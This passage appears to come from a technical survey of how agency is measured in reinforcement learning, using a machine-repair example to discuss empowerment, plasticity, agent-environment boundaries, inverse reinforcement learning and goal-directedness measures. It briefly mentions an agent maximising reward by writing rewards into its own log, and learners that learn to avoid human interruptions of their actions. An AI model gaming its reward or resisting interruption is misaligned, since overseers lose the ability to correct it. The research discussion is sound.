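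They conclude that an agent's plasticity strictly determines how much empowerment it can achieve, but the theorem only limits the sum of the two. Every policy in the table is well below that limit, which is one bit. A mechanic who never services the machine could increase both quantities by starting to service it, for example nine times out of ten when it is broken.

This matters for their suggestion, which they call speculative, that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. If we measure what each policy actually sends, no policy in the table qualifies, not even the best one. The forgetful mechanic who skips one repair in ten qualifies, despite earning less. If we instead measure what the mechanic could send under other policies, the best mechanic qualifies too. But if we also allow for other policies when measuring plasticity, a coin-tosser qualifies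 as well, so whether a system counts as an agent depends on which alternative policies we allow. And because of the mirror, the machine has both quantities whenever the mechanic has both in the actual interaction.

The mechanic with the fixed rule "service only when broken" has the highest plasticity in the table, even though it does not learn. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, warns that a high value can reflect mere reactivity and recommends reporting it alongside a measure of how much the system's parameters change.

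Plasticity also depends on how much the environment varies. Abel and colleagues note that it is zero for every agent in a deterministic environment, because past actions determine the observations. A robot that turns whenever it sees a wall has no plasticity in a maze that never changes, but it may have some relative to a set of environments that includes random changes to the maze. Abel and colleagues also suggest measuring how observations influence an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions.

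### Choosing policies for their plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out how to find policies that maximise a step-by-step version of plasticity. At each step, the policy earns the information that the new state gives about the new action, for someone who knows the previous state s and action a. With s' for the new state and a' for the new action, the equation is

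V(s,a) = max over π of E[ log( π(a'|s,a,s') / q(a'|s,a) ) + γ V(s',a') ]

where q(a'|s,a) is the average probability of a' over all the states that could have followed. The logarithm is large if the action fits this particular new state but would have been unlikely after the others. Because q depends on the policy in all the possible new states, the method has to choose their actions together, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation treats each state separately. Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that some deterministic policy is always optimal.

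On a small problem with two states and two actions, their method settled on a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger grid world, an agent had to choose between a room where it could move freely and one where every action led to a random square. It went to the random room, where its actions made no difference but each new position was hard to predict. They also found that policies with the same value under their equation could differ in total plasticity, so the equation is not an exact substitute for Abel and colleagues' definition.

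For the machine, "service only when broken" maximises both this quantity and the average reward. This agreement depends on repairs being unreliable. If a service always fixed a broken machine, the same policy would earn more reward, but its plasticity would fall from 0.72 to 0.60 bits per step, because the mechanic would know in advance that the machine would work after each repair.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) studies the interfaces, or "bridges", through which an agent senses and acts. Some settings belong to the agent, such as where it points a camera, and others belong to the environment, such as the lighting. If everything that relates actions and observations passes through a record of at most b bits, the two directed flows together can't exceed b bits. Suppose the mechanic works remotely over a line that carries 100 bits a day in total. Reports about the machine and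 instructions to it must then share those 100 bits, even if thousands of different reports and instructions are possible.

### Variables that no action affects

Suppose the machine breaks more often on hot days. The temperature then belongs in the state, although the mechanic can't change it. We can separate such a variable by writing the state as a pair (x, e), where x is the condition of the machine and e is the temperature, and checking whether the transition dynamics split into

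P(x', e' | x, e, a) = P(e' | e) × P(x' | x, e, a)

The first factor contains neither the action nor the machine's condition. If this equation holds, no policy changes the probabilities of future temperatures, and empowerment over the temperature alone is zero for any number of steps. The equation can fail even when the action has no direct effect on e. If a running machine heats the room, e depends on x, so a repair now makes the room warmer later.

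A variable that no action affects can still matter for choosing actions. For example, preventive service may be worthwhile only in hot weather. Such a variable can also contribute to plasticity. But if part of the reward depends only on such variables, like the cost of cooling an office next door, that part has the same expected total under every policy, so we can ignore it when comparing policies.

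We can treat the chance events in the machine itself in a similar way. Csaky represents any random process with a finite number of steps as a deterministic one by moving all the noise into a hidden variable that is fixed at the start. For the machine, this variable can be a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each step. A broken machine recovers without a service if the number for that step is below 0.1, and with a service if it is below 0.8. The mechanic can't affect the numbers, but in the 70 per cent of cases where the number is between 0.1 and 0.8, the mechanic's choice decides whether the machine recovers. A working machine breaks if the number is below 0.2 when it is left alone, or below 0.05 when it is serviced, so the choice decides the outcome in 15 per cent of cases.

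However, these percentages depend on how we draw the random numbers, not just on the transition table. We could equally well use two independent random numbers at each step, one for what happens with a service and one for what happens without. The table would be the same, but the choice would now matter for a broken machine in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of cases, including 2 per cent in which the service would prevent a recovery. The table gives the probability of each result under each action, but not how often the two actions would have led to different results on the same occasion.

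### Capacity, use and the choice of baseline

An electronic coin that switches a lamp on or off at every step has one bit of empowerment and uses all of it. A careful mechanic with the machine has at most 0.40 bits in any one step. High empowerment shows that a system's outputs could make a large difference, but not that anything selects them for their effects. Klyubin and colleagues state that they measure a potential, which in general is not the same as the change an agent actually makes.

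A system's choices may also make a difference that is irrelevant to its task. In one of Csaky's test problems, an agent could either set an 8-bit display that had no effect on anything else or identify a hidden 4-bit quantity that it needed for the task. An agent that maximised empowerment chose the display and succeeded 6.2 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among 16 possibilities. Csaky's own method succeeded every time because it counted control only where this helped to identify the hidden quantity or affected later rewards. However, someone had to specify in advance which hidden quantity mattered.

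Some researchers nevertheless use empowerment to measure agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using it to distinguish systems with no, intermediate and high agency, and test the idea on a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. They calculate empowerment from the observations that the agent expects, based on its own model of the maze. By this measure, a mechanic who believed that services were useless would have no empowerment, however well the services worked. Besides empowerment, they require an agent to act on beliefs and desires.

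A different weakness of Todorov's cost is that someone has to decide what counts as no control. If a contractor services the machine at every step unless told to stop, the passive dynamics could just as well be the two "service" rows. Letting the contractor service a broken machine would then have a cost of zero, and stopping the service would have a cost of about 1.15 nats.

Todorov's method for converting ordinary MDPs chooses the passive dynamics for mathematical convenience, so that the KL divergence plus a fixed cost for each state exactly matches the given cost of every action. In a machine-repair example with 100 states, the resulting policy had a cost 1 per cent higher than the best policy's, compared with 64 per cent higher for choosing at random. For the small machine, if we treat each unit of lost reward as one nat, the method gives a broken machine a passive chance of recovery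 of about 0.34, which matches neither leaving it alone nor servicing it. Multiplying all the rewards by ten lowers that chance to about 0.01, even though the machine and the best policy stay the same.

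## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Empowerment and plasticity measure the information that passes between actions and observations, so they also depend on which signals count as actions. When the mechanic services the machine, the action could be the decision, the movement of the arm or the turning of a bolt. Each choice puts the boundary between agent and environment in a different place.

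### What the agent can change at will

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. This usually puts the boundary inside the body. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent can know about what lies beyond it, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

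Rewards also come from outside the agent, even though an animal's body presumably computes them, because the reward defines the task. A mechanic who could write any reward into the log would get the most reward by entering large numbers without working on the machine. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) leaves open whether the reward function is inside the agent or the reward arrives with each observation. Placing the function inside the agent is compatible with treating rewards as external, as long as the agent can't alter the function.

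By this rule, the mechanic's arm and spanner belong to the environment. Suppose the spanner slips in a fifth of services, leaving the machine as if nobody had touched it, and a service with a firm grip repairs a broken machine with probability 0.975. The overall chance of a repair is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8. This matches the figure in the machine's table, so the table may already account for these slips. If we count the spanner as part of the agent, the action becomes "grip and turn", and empowerment over a broken machine rises from 0.40 to 0.68 bits. But the mechanic hasn't gained any control, because the higher figure assumes that somebody can choose whether the spanner slips.

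The rule that anything an agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to its environment is harder to apply to habits. A mechanic who can't stop servicing broken machines can't change that habit at will, so a literal reading of the rule puts the habit in the environment. It would also put a Q-learning program's table of values there, because the program can't set the entries arbitrarily, and only an output signal would be left in the agent. The rule seems to be meant for the things that actions affect, and it gives little guidance about the machinery that selects the actions. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel and colleagues count that machinery, including parameters, memory and update rules, as part of the agent's own state.

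Sutton and Barto let the boundary between agent and environment depend on the purpose of the model. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, the turning forces on the tyres, or choices of where to go, and in a textbook exercise they ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. Several agents can operate at different levels. If a workshop manager decides which machines to repair, that decision is part of the state the mechanic faces.

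The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on the activity. Harutyunyan noted in 2020 that we could plausibly draw the boundary either way, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) report in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) raises the same question about a craftsman with specialised tools, and quotes a view that the boundary of a mind can move inwards and outwards over time.

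Abel and colleagues judge agency relative to a reference frame, and the boundary is one part of that frame. They acknowledge that the boundary may seem different from the other parts, because choosing it amounts to choosing which system to ask about. The mechanic alone and the mechanic with a spanner are two systems, so different answers about them need not conflict.

### The same program with the boundary moved

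*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that even in a computer program, it isn't always clear which parts are the agent and which are the environment if the code is one long series of statements.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examines what depends on where we draw the boundary. Suppose a video game produces a detailed picture, a preprocessing step shrinks it, and a neural network uses the small picture to estimate the value of each action. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The program does the same thing either way, but the true values being estimated can differ, because the state is the detailed picture if the shrinking belongs to the agent and the small picture if it belongs to the environment.

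Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which occur equally often. The only action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The program doesn't distinguish the situations and predicts 0.5 in both. If the step that loses the distinction belongs to the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong every time. If that step belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, its reward is random with a mean of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right.

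This affects what we can prove about the program. A standard type of theorem guarantees a minimum average reward, with a deduction if the program can't represent the true values. In this example, the theorem guarantees 0.5 if the lossy step belongs to the environment, but only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 if it belongs to the agent, even though the program earns 0.5 either way. Jiang shows how to restate the assumptions using only averages over data that the program could collect, which guarantees 0.5 for both boundaries.

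Moving a random-number generator across the boundary has larger effects. Suppose that, as before, a random number between 0 and 1 settles at each step what would happen with a service and without one. If we add the current number to the state, the best policy services the machine only when this changes the outcome. With γ = 0.9, the values averaged over the number are:

| Policy and state | From W | From B |
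|---|---|---|
| Best policy, number not in the state | 7.66 | 6.36 |
| Best policy, number in the state | 8.94 | 7.60 |
| "Service only when broken", number in the state | 7.66 | 6.36 |

A mechanic who can't see the number still can't do better than 7.66 and 6.36. The policy "service only when broken" also keeps its average values, although the value of a broken machine under it is now 6.59 if the service will succeed with that number and 5.42 if it won't. This agrees with Jiang's general list: the values of individual states, the best policy and the best achievable value all depend on the boundary, but the expected reward of a fixed policy from the given starting distribution doesn't, because we can estimate it by running the policy and averaging, without deciding what the states are.

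Jiang calls the extreme choice "boundary 0", which puts all the random numbers that will ever be needed in the state. An optimal policy for this boundary can use the outcome of every chance event in advance, so it can be a poor example for a learner without that information.

Jiang proves that demonstrations from an expert who observes more than the learner can be completely useless. Suppose a task ends by giving a reward of 1 with probability p, where p depends on the earlier actions and is always at least 1/2. Now suppose the task instead ends with a random move to one of two rooms, the first with probability p, and a different button gives the reward of 1 in each room. A learner that can't tell the rooms apart should always press the first room's button. It then gets the reward with probability p, so its earlier actions should still aim to raise p. An expert who can tell the rooms apart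 gets the reward whatever p is, so the expert's earlier actions can be arbitrary, and the learner gains nothing by copying them.

Another of Jiang's propositions shows that a finite amount of data isn't always enough to tell whether a program can represent the true values. Suppose an observer sees each of a vast number of broken machines once. Either a coin toss decides whether each machine recovers, or a list drawn up at random beforehand does. Predicting a 0.5 chance of recovery for every machine is right in the first case and off by 0.5 for every machine in the second, but the records look alike. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to return a machine to the same state and try again.

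### Memory outside the head

Memory can also lie on either side of the boundary. The mechanic who services a machine only if it was also broken one step earlier has to remember whether it was. The mechanic could instead record this with a chalk mark on the machine's door. The machine would work just as often, but the mechanic's policy would now depend only on the present state, which includes the mark. Writing the mark would also count as an action. Someone who can choose whether to leave a mark and then see it has one bit of empowerment from this alone, whereas remembering the same fact adds none, because the information never passes through the environment.

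*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) builds on a case from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the notebook is always available, it plays the same part for Otto as memory does for Inga. Critics reply that the notebook may be closely coupled to Otto's thinking without being part of it.

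Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that the Markov property implies a clean boundary between agent and environment. If the state already contains everything relevant, the agent doesn't need to add to it by taking notes or tidying a workbench. If the state is incomplete, the agent's actions also help to create it, so agent and environment are no longer cleanly separate. The claim about the boundary seems too strong. The Markov property may make a clean division possible, but it doesn't determine where the division falls, since Jiang's example has the property with the boundary in either place.

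Harutyunyan and colleagues also argue that maximising reward isn't enough to explain note-taking, and propose a second principle, "coherence", a drive towards a good coupling between agent and environment. One of their reasons is that writing a note earns no immediate reward, and a standard learning method treats the effects of missing information as noise, so it may discover the benefit only by luck. This is a good reason to expect trouble in learning, but if the state includes the chalk mark, the ordinary Bellman equation gives the mark the right value. They accept that useful notes may well maximise reward, and say that their question is what drives the behaviour. An MDP doesn't specify what drives any action, including an ordinary repair.

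### When the chosen action is not the one that happens

Sometimes a policy selects one action and another takes place. Suppose the workshop installs a guard that cancels nine in ten services on broken machines, at no charge, and none on working ones. If the action is the mechanic's order, the guard belongs to the environment. An ordered repair then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 and costs 0.03 on average. If the action is what actually happens to the machine, the machine's table stays the same and the guard becomes part of whatever selects the action. Both descriptions give the same induced chain.

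The choice does matter to a program that learns from the record. If a Q-learning program records its orders, it learns that they rarely repair a broken machine, which makes preventive service worthwhile. With γ = 0.9, its best policy is to order a service at every step, which is worth 5.90 from a working machine, compared with 5.72 for ordering only when the machine is broken. If the program instead records what happened to the machine, it learns the original values, because the few repairs that go ahead succeed as often as before and its calculation assumes that the best action will always be carried out later. It therefore leaves working machines alone and earns less.

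Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed how several common learning algorithms respond when their chosen actions are changed. Some ignore the changes, while others learn to avoid changes that lower the reward. A developer who needs to interrupt a program may prefer the kind that ignores the changes, even though it earns less reward.

Sutton and Barto's rule favours treating the order as the action, since the mechanic can't control the guard. But under the same rule, an injured arm would be part of the environment, although many people would say the injury happened to the agent.

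### Other choosers as part of the environment

If we keep moving the boundary inwards until the environment contains the mechanic's whole policy, no action is left to choose and only the Markov chain induced by that policy remains. A different problem arises when the environment contains another learner.

Suppose two mechanics, Alice and Bob, look after the machine. Each earns 1 for every step that begins with the machine working, and each pays for their own services. Two services in the same step are no better than one. If Bob services a broken machine with probability q, it recovers with probability 0.1 + 0.7q when Alice leaves it alone. This is the entry P(W|B, leave alone) in Alice's table, and it rises from 0.1 to 0.8 as Bob learns to make repairs. Once q exceeds about 0.63, Alice does better to leave the repairs to Bob, and if she does, Bob's table changes too.

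The probabilities for each pair of actions stay fixed, but the table each mechanic faces changes because it averages over what the other one does. We can restore fixed dynamics by adding Bob's memory to the state, as with a single learning program, but Alice usually can't observe that memory. We can also draw the boundary around both mechanics and treat them as one agent that chooses pairs of actions. That agent would have exactly one of them service a broken machine, although the workshop may have nobody who can decide which one.

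### Looking for a boundary in the dynamics

In all of these cases, somebody supplies the boundary. A common proposal for finding agents from the dynamics alone uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. *unsupervised agent discovery*, a forum post on finding agents in raw data, sorts all variables into sensory, active, internal and external ones. In a perfect blanket, the internal and external variables influence each other only through the sensory and active ones.

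One problem the post raises is that agents move, as gliders do in the Game of Life. Another is that all real boundaries leak. For example, a mechanic's body warms the workshop whatever the mechanic decides. The only exact physical blanket, according to the post, is the light cone, which limits how far any influence can have travelled.

Biehl also points out that when two gliders collide, a method that looks for structures at each moment separately finds patterns before and after the collision but can't determine which of them, if any, are the same glider. We then can't attribute a sequence of actions to a single agent, so we can't ask what goal the sequence serves. Biehl therefore tests whole patterns in space and time, and counts a pattern as an entity if every part makes the other parts more probable. Unlike a fixed set of variables, which is present in every possible history of the chain,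 such a pattern can exist in one history and not in another.

This test doesn't always give the boundary we would expect. Under the policy "service only when broken", the machine is broken in 20 per cent of steps, and its successive states are independent. The pattern "broken now and broken at the next step" has probability 0.04, which is the product of its parts' probabilities, so it isn't an entity. The pattern "broken now and serviced now" has probability 0.2, five times the product for its parts, so it is an entity. On these variables, the test links the broken machine to the mechanic's service but not to its own next state. More detailed variables, such as the position of every bolt, would presumably link the machine's successive states, but we would have to choose those variables.

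The search also takes a lot of computation. There are 115,974 ways to cut a pattern of ten elements into smaller parts, and about 5 × 10^13 for twenty elements. Biehl acknowledges that large systems would require significant approximations.

### Agents made of the same stuff as their environment

The MDP leaves out the fact that the program controlling the machine runs on a computer in the same physical world. Suppose the computer stands next to the machine, and a program that does long calculations heats the room enough to raise the machine's chance of breaking from 0.2 to 0.25. A simpler program could follow the same policy, "service only when broken", without heating the room. The simpler program would earn 0.74 per step and the other 0.69. A policy specifies only which actions occur, so it can't represent the difference between the two programs.

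This is an example of a general objection from researchers who study embedded agency. They argue that the usual models place the agent outside its environment and let it act on that environment through a known function. A real agent is one physical system among others, and some of its parts can change or work against each other. It also can't hold a complete model of the world. A computer with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, but a workshop that contains this computer and 10 other bits has more than a million, so the computer can't represent them all exactly.

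Orseau and Ring's model of space-time embedded agents removes the separation between agent and environment. The environment runs the agent's program and may alter it, and the agent has only as much time and space for computation as the environment provides. The only remaining choice is the initial program. For the overheated workshop, we would therefore compare whole programs, including the heat they produce, instead of policies. Somebody outside the model still makes that comparison. This is natural if the question is what a designer should build, but it doesn't settle which part of the workshop is the agent after the program starts.

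A less drastic change is to limit the agent's resources. The bounded agents in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* have only finitely many internal states. This accounts for limited memory, but the environment can still affect the agent only through its observations, so the model cannot represent a computer that crashes because of the heat.

Another reply is that no exact boundary exists in the physical details, and that the agent is part of a coarser description. Most of what happens inside the computer makes no difference to the rest of the workshop, which depends mainly on whether a service takes place. If the computer's heat raised the chance of a breakdown only from 0.2 to 0.201, the average reward would fall from 0.740 to 0.739, and a model with a clean boundary would be accurate enough for almost any purpose. If the heat raised the chance to 0.25, the model would have to include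 the heat as one of the program's effects.

The right boundary may also change over time. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. If the mechanic learned to hold the spanner so well that it never slipped, the mechanic could "grip and turn" at will, and the 0.68 bits would correctly measure the mechanic's control.

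## Reading goals and beliefs into a system

Anyone who watches a mechanic service a machine every time it breaks will probably say that the mechanic wants the machine to work and believes that servicing it will repair it. The policy "service only when broken" contains neither that desire nor that belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may describe a system this way if doing so helps us predict what it does. In this method, which he called the intentional stance, we treat the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what makes sense given them.

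*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post, compares the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, which works well for a rock sliding down a slope. In the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that a thing will do what its designer built it to do, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do.

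Dennett treats the choice between stances as practical. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he holds that some computers are intentional systems, whether or not they can be conscious or have thoughts, because the intentional stance predicts them most efficiently. Even a thermostat can qualify. We can explain why it closed the switch at noon by saying that it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, replies with a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many different ways, triggered by different sensations. These behaviours probably share no physiological feature that its other behaviour lacks, but the goal of getting food unites them. One simple mechanism already accounts for everything a thermostat does, so attributing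 a goal to it adds no unity.

### Some reward fits any behaviour

To turn the intentional stance into a calculation, we need a way to infer a goal from a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for a reward function that would make the observed actions optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there are a great many. One of them is always the reward that is zero everywhere, because it makes all policies equally good.

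Ruling out the zero reward doesn't narrow the possibilities much. Suppose we know the machine's transition dynamics, the discount factor of 0.9, and that a working step is worth 1, and we want to infer the cost c of a service from the policy "service only when broken". Under this policy, a working machine is worth 1 + c more than a broken one. Servicing a broken machine is therefore worthwhile if c is at most 0.63(1 + c), and leaving a working one alone is worthwhile if c is at least 0.135(1 + c). Both conditions hold for any c between about 0.16 and 1.70. The true cost is 0.3, but we couldn't distinguish it from 1.5 even with a perfect record of the mechanic's behaviour.

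Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from the alternatives. One version maximises the smaller of the mechanic's two margins and gives a cost of about 0.62, twice the true figure. The rule always produces an answer, but the mechanic's behaviour doesn't support that answer over the others in the range.

More varied evidence narrows the range. Suppose services became less reliable and repaired a broken machine with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. If a mechanic who knew this kept the same policy, the cost would have to be between 0.27 and 0.73. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give conditions under which the reward can be determined up to an added constant. They assume a chooser who randomises in a particular way, so that better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur.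 How often the worse actions occur then shows how much worse they are. An observer also needs to see the chooser act on the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

All of this assumes that the mechanic is good at getting what the mechanic wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. An observer who knows the policy π knows only that p(R) = π, and for every R there is some p that makes this true. Among the pairs that fit the mechanic are:

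| What the mechanic wants | How the mechanic plans |
|---|---|
| A working machine at low cost | Well |
| A broken machine at high cost | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | Follows "service only when broken" whatever the reward |
| To perform exactly the actions of "service only when broken" | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Watching the mechanic in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, because each pair could fit the new behaviour too.

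Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the first row over the others. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. A short extra program can apply a pair's planner to its reward to produce the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The last two rows are hardly more complicated than the policy, because they only add a few instructions to it. The second row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs. For a real person, a sensible description would also have to record which actions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to make it longer than the degenerate ones.

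The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single character. Still, it would be odd for a claim about what people want to depend on choosing such a language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that people share assumptions about goals and planning that don't come from observation.

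### Comparing an agent with a device

Dennett's test concerns prediction, so an observer can leave open which goal is the true one and compare descriptions that use goals with descriptions that don't. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with Bayes' rule. A device description gives a system's outputs directly as a function of its past inputs and outputs. An agent description gives a goal, and derives the outputs by working out which actions best achieve it, with some allowance for error. Each class contains many descriptions with prior weights. Let M_d be the average probability that the devices give to the observed outputs, and M_g the average probability that the agents give to them. If the two classes start out equally likely, then

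P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, a description in terms of goals is about as short as a mechanical one. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is as reactive as the thermostat because it picks moves without searching ahead. But saying that it "wants to win at Go" is much shorter than describing it mechanically, which requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

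Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10^14 different rules. An agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon. The results are negative log likelihoods, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a class gave to the observed moves, so a lower number is a better prediction:

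| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A difference of 6.85 for the straight path means that the path was about 940 times as probable under the agents as under the devices. The long detour was also more probable under the agents, since a device that happens to end up at a balloon so hard to reach is unlikely. The change of balloon was more probable under the agents only because Orseau and colleagues let the goal switch midway. With a fixed goal, the agents' figure was 92.14, and the triangle would have been classified as a device.

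For the random moves, the method gives the device description a probability of 92 per cent. This is misleading, because assigning each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either class. The method assumes that every system is either an agent or a device, so a system that fits neither description is still classified as one of them.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how we penalize the complexity of a description. The most general prior weighs each program by its length. Under this prior, a device description can contain a planner and a goal, so it is at most a fixed amount longer than the agent description, however complicated the behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalizes computing time. But it doesn't count the time their agents spend planning, so almost everything might look like an agent,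 and they suggest penalizing goals more heavily to compensate. They accept that the result is relative to the observer, and they describe their definition of agency as relative in the paper's title.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two criticisms in *Discovering Agents*. The first is that in a small decision problem, there is nothing in the policy to compress. If a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, its policy is already as short as any goal that could explain it.

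The workshop is nearly that small. A log of 100 steps might show the machine working for 80 and broken for 20, with the mechanic following "service only when broken" at every step. If the agents have four possible goals, one for each deterministic stationary policy, and one error rate between 0 and 1/2, they give the mechanic's actions a probability of about 1/202. Devices with a separate service rate for each state, each anywhere between 0 and 1, give them a probability of 1/(81 × 21) = 1/1701. The probability under the agents is about eight times as high, but only because they have one adjustable rate and the devices have two. If the devices are instead the same four policies with a shared error rate, they also give about 1/202, and the two probabilities would remain equal in a longer log.

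The second criticism is that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so it could pass as an agent with that goal. Kenton and colleagues would instead check whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, and the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe. Their example is perhaps a weak test of the method, because "it stays where it is" is about the shortest possible device description. The criticism is stronger for an object whose responses take many words to list but happen to serve a goal that can be stated briefly.

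### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A system may also be goal-directed to a degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is high if we can predict a system's decisions much better by assuming that it pursues some goal than by guessing at random.

The hypothesis has to cover incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. For every expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. This assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

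π_β(a|s) = exp(β × U(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β × U(s,b))

where U(s,a) is the expected utility of action a in state s, and the sum runs over the available actions b. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. For an MDP with many steps, the same formula applies with a version of the long-run value in place of U. The measure is then

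MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

where |A| is the number of actions and the sum runs over the decisions. The second term subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

In their example, a mouse has a piece of cheese to its left or right and heads towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69, and one that moves at random would score 0.

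A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the measure shows how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and note that one could give such cases a negative score. Multiplying the utilities by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score.

They also prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. If no action influences the utility, all policies have the same expected utility. The most random policy that achieves it is then the uniform one, which predicts the system's actions no better than guessing. So a mechanic who can only leave the machine alone or press an unconnected button has zero MEG towards a working machine, and zero empowerment. Reward-fitting and optimality lack this property, because every policy is optimal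 for a utility that no action affects.

The score depends heavily on which variables we include. Consider a single decision by a mechanic who services only broken machines, when the machine works with probability 0.8. If the utility is 1 for a machine that works at the next step, minus 0.3 for a service, this policy is the only optimal one and scores 0.69. If we leave out the cost, the best policy is to service every machine, and the mechanic's score falls to about 0.002. An observer who hadn't thought of the cost would conclude that the mechanic was barely pursuing anything. A jammed relay that services the machine at every step would score 0.69 for the goal of a working machine, so this measure, like the device comparison, can mistake an accident for the pursuit of a goal.

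MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares between them. At each step, wind pushes it one square further up with probability 0.3. The researchers computed MEG for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility function found with a small neural network.

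In one experiment, they varied how often the agent acted at random:

| Share of random actions | MEG, true reward | MEG, fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random. At 0.1, the true-reward score is already far below the 37.8 scored by an optimal policy for a single goal square. This is probably because the score assumes a policy of the form π_β, which makes serious mistakes much less often than harmless ones, whereas this agent was as likely to slip next to the cliff as anywhere else. A few badly placed errors can therefore hide most of the evidence for a goal.

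In the other experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each:

| Goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When there are more goal squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The true-reward score therefore falls, apart from a small rise at the end. The fitted score stays high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the fitted score is below the true-reward score. This can happen because the search for a utility function can miss the best one, so the fitted score is only a lower bound.

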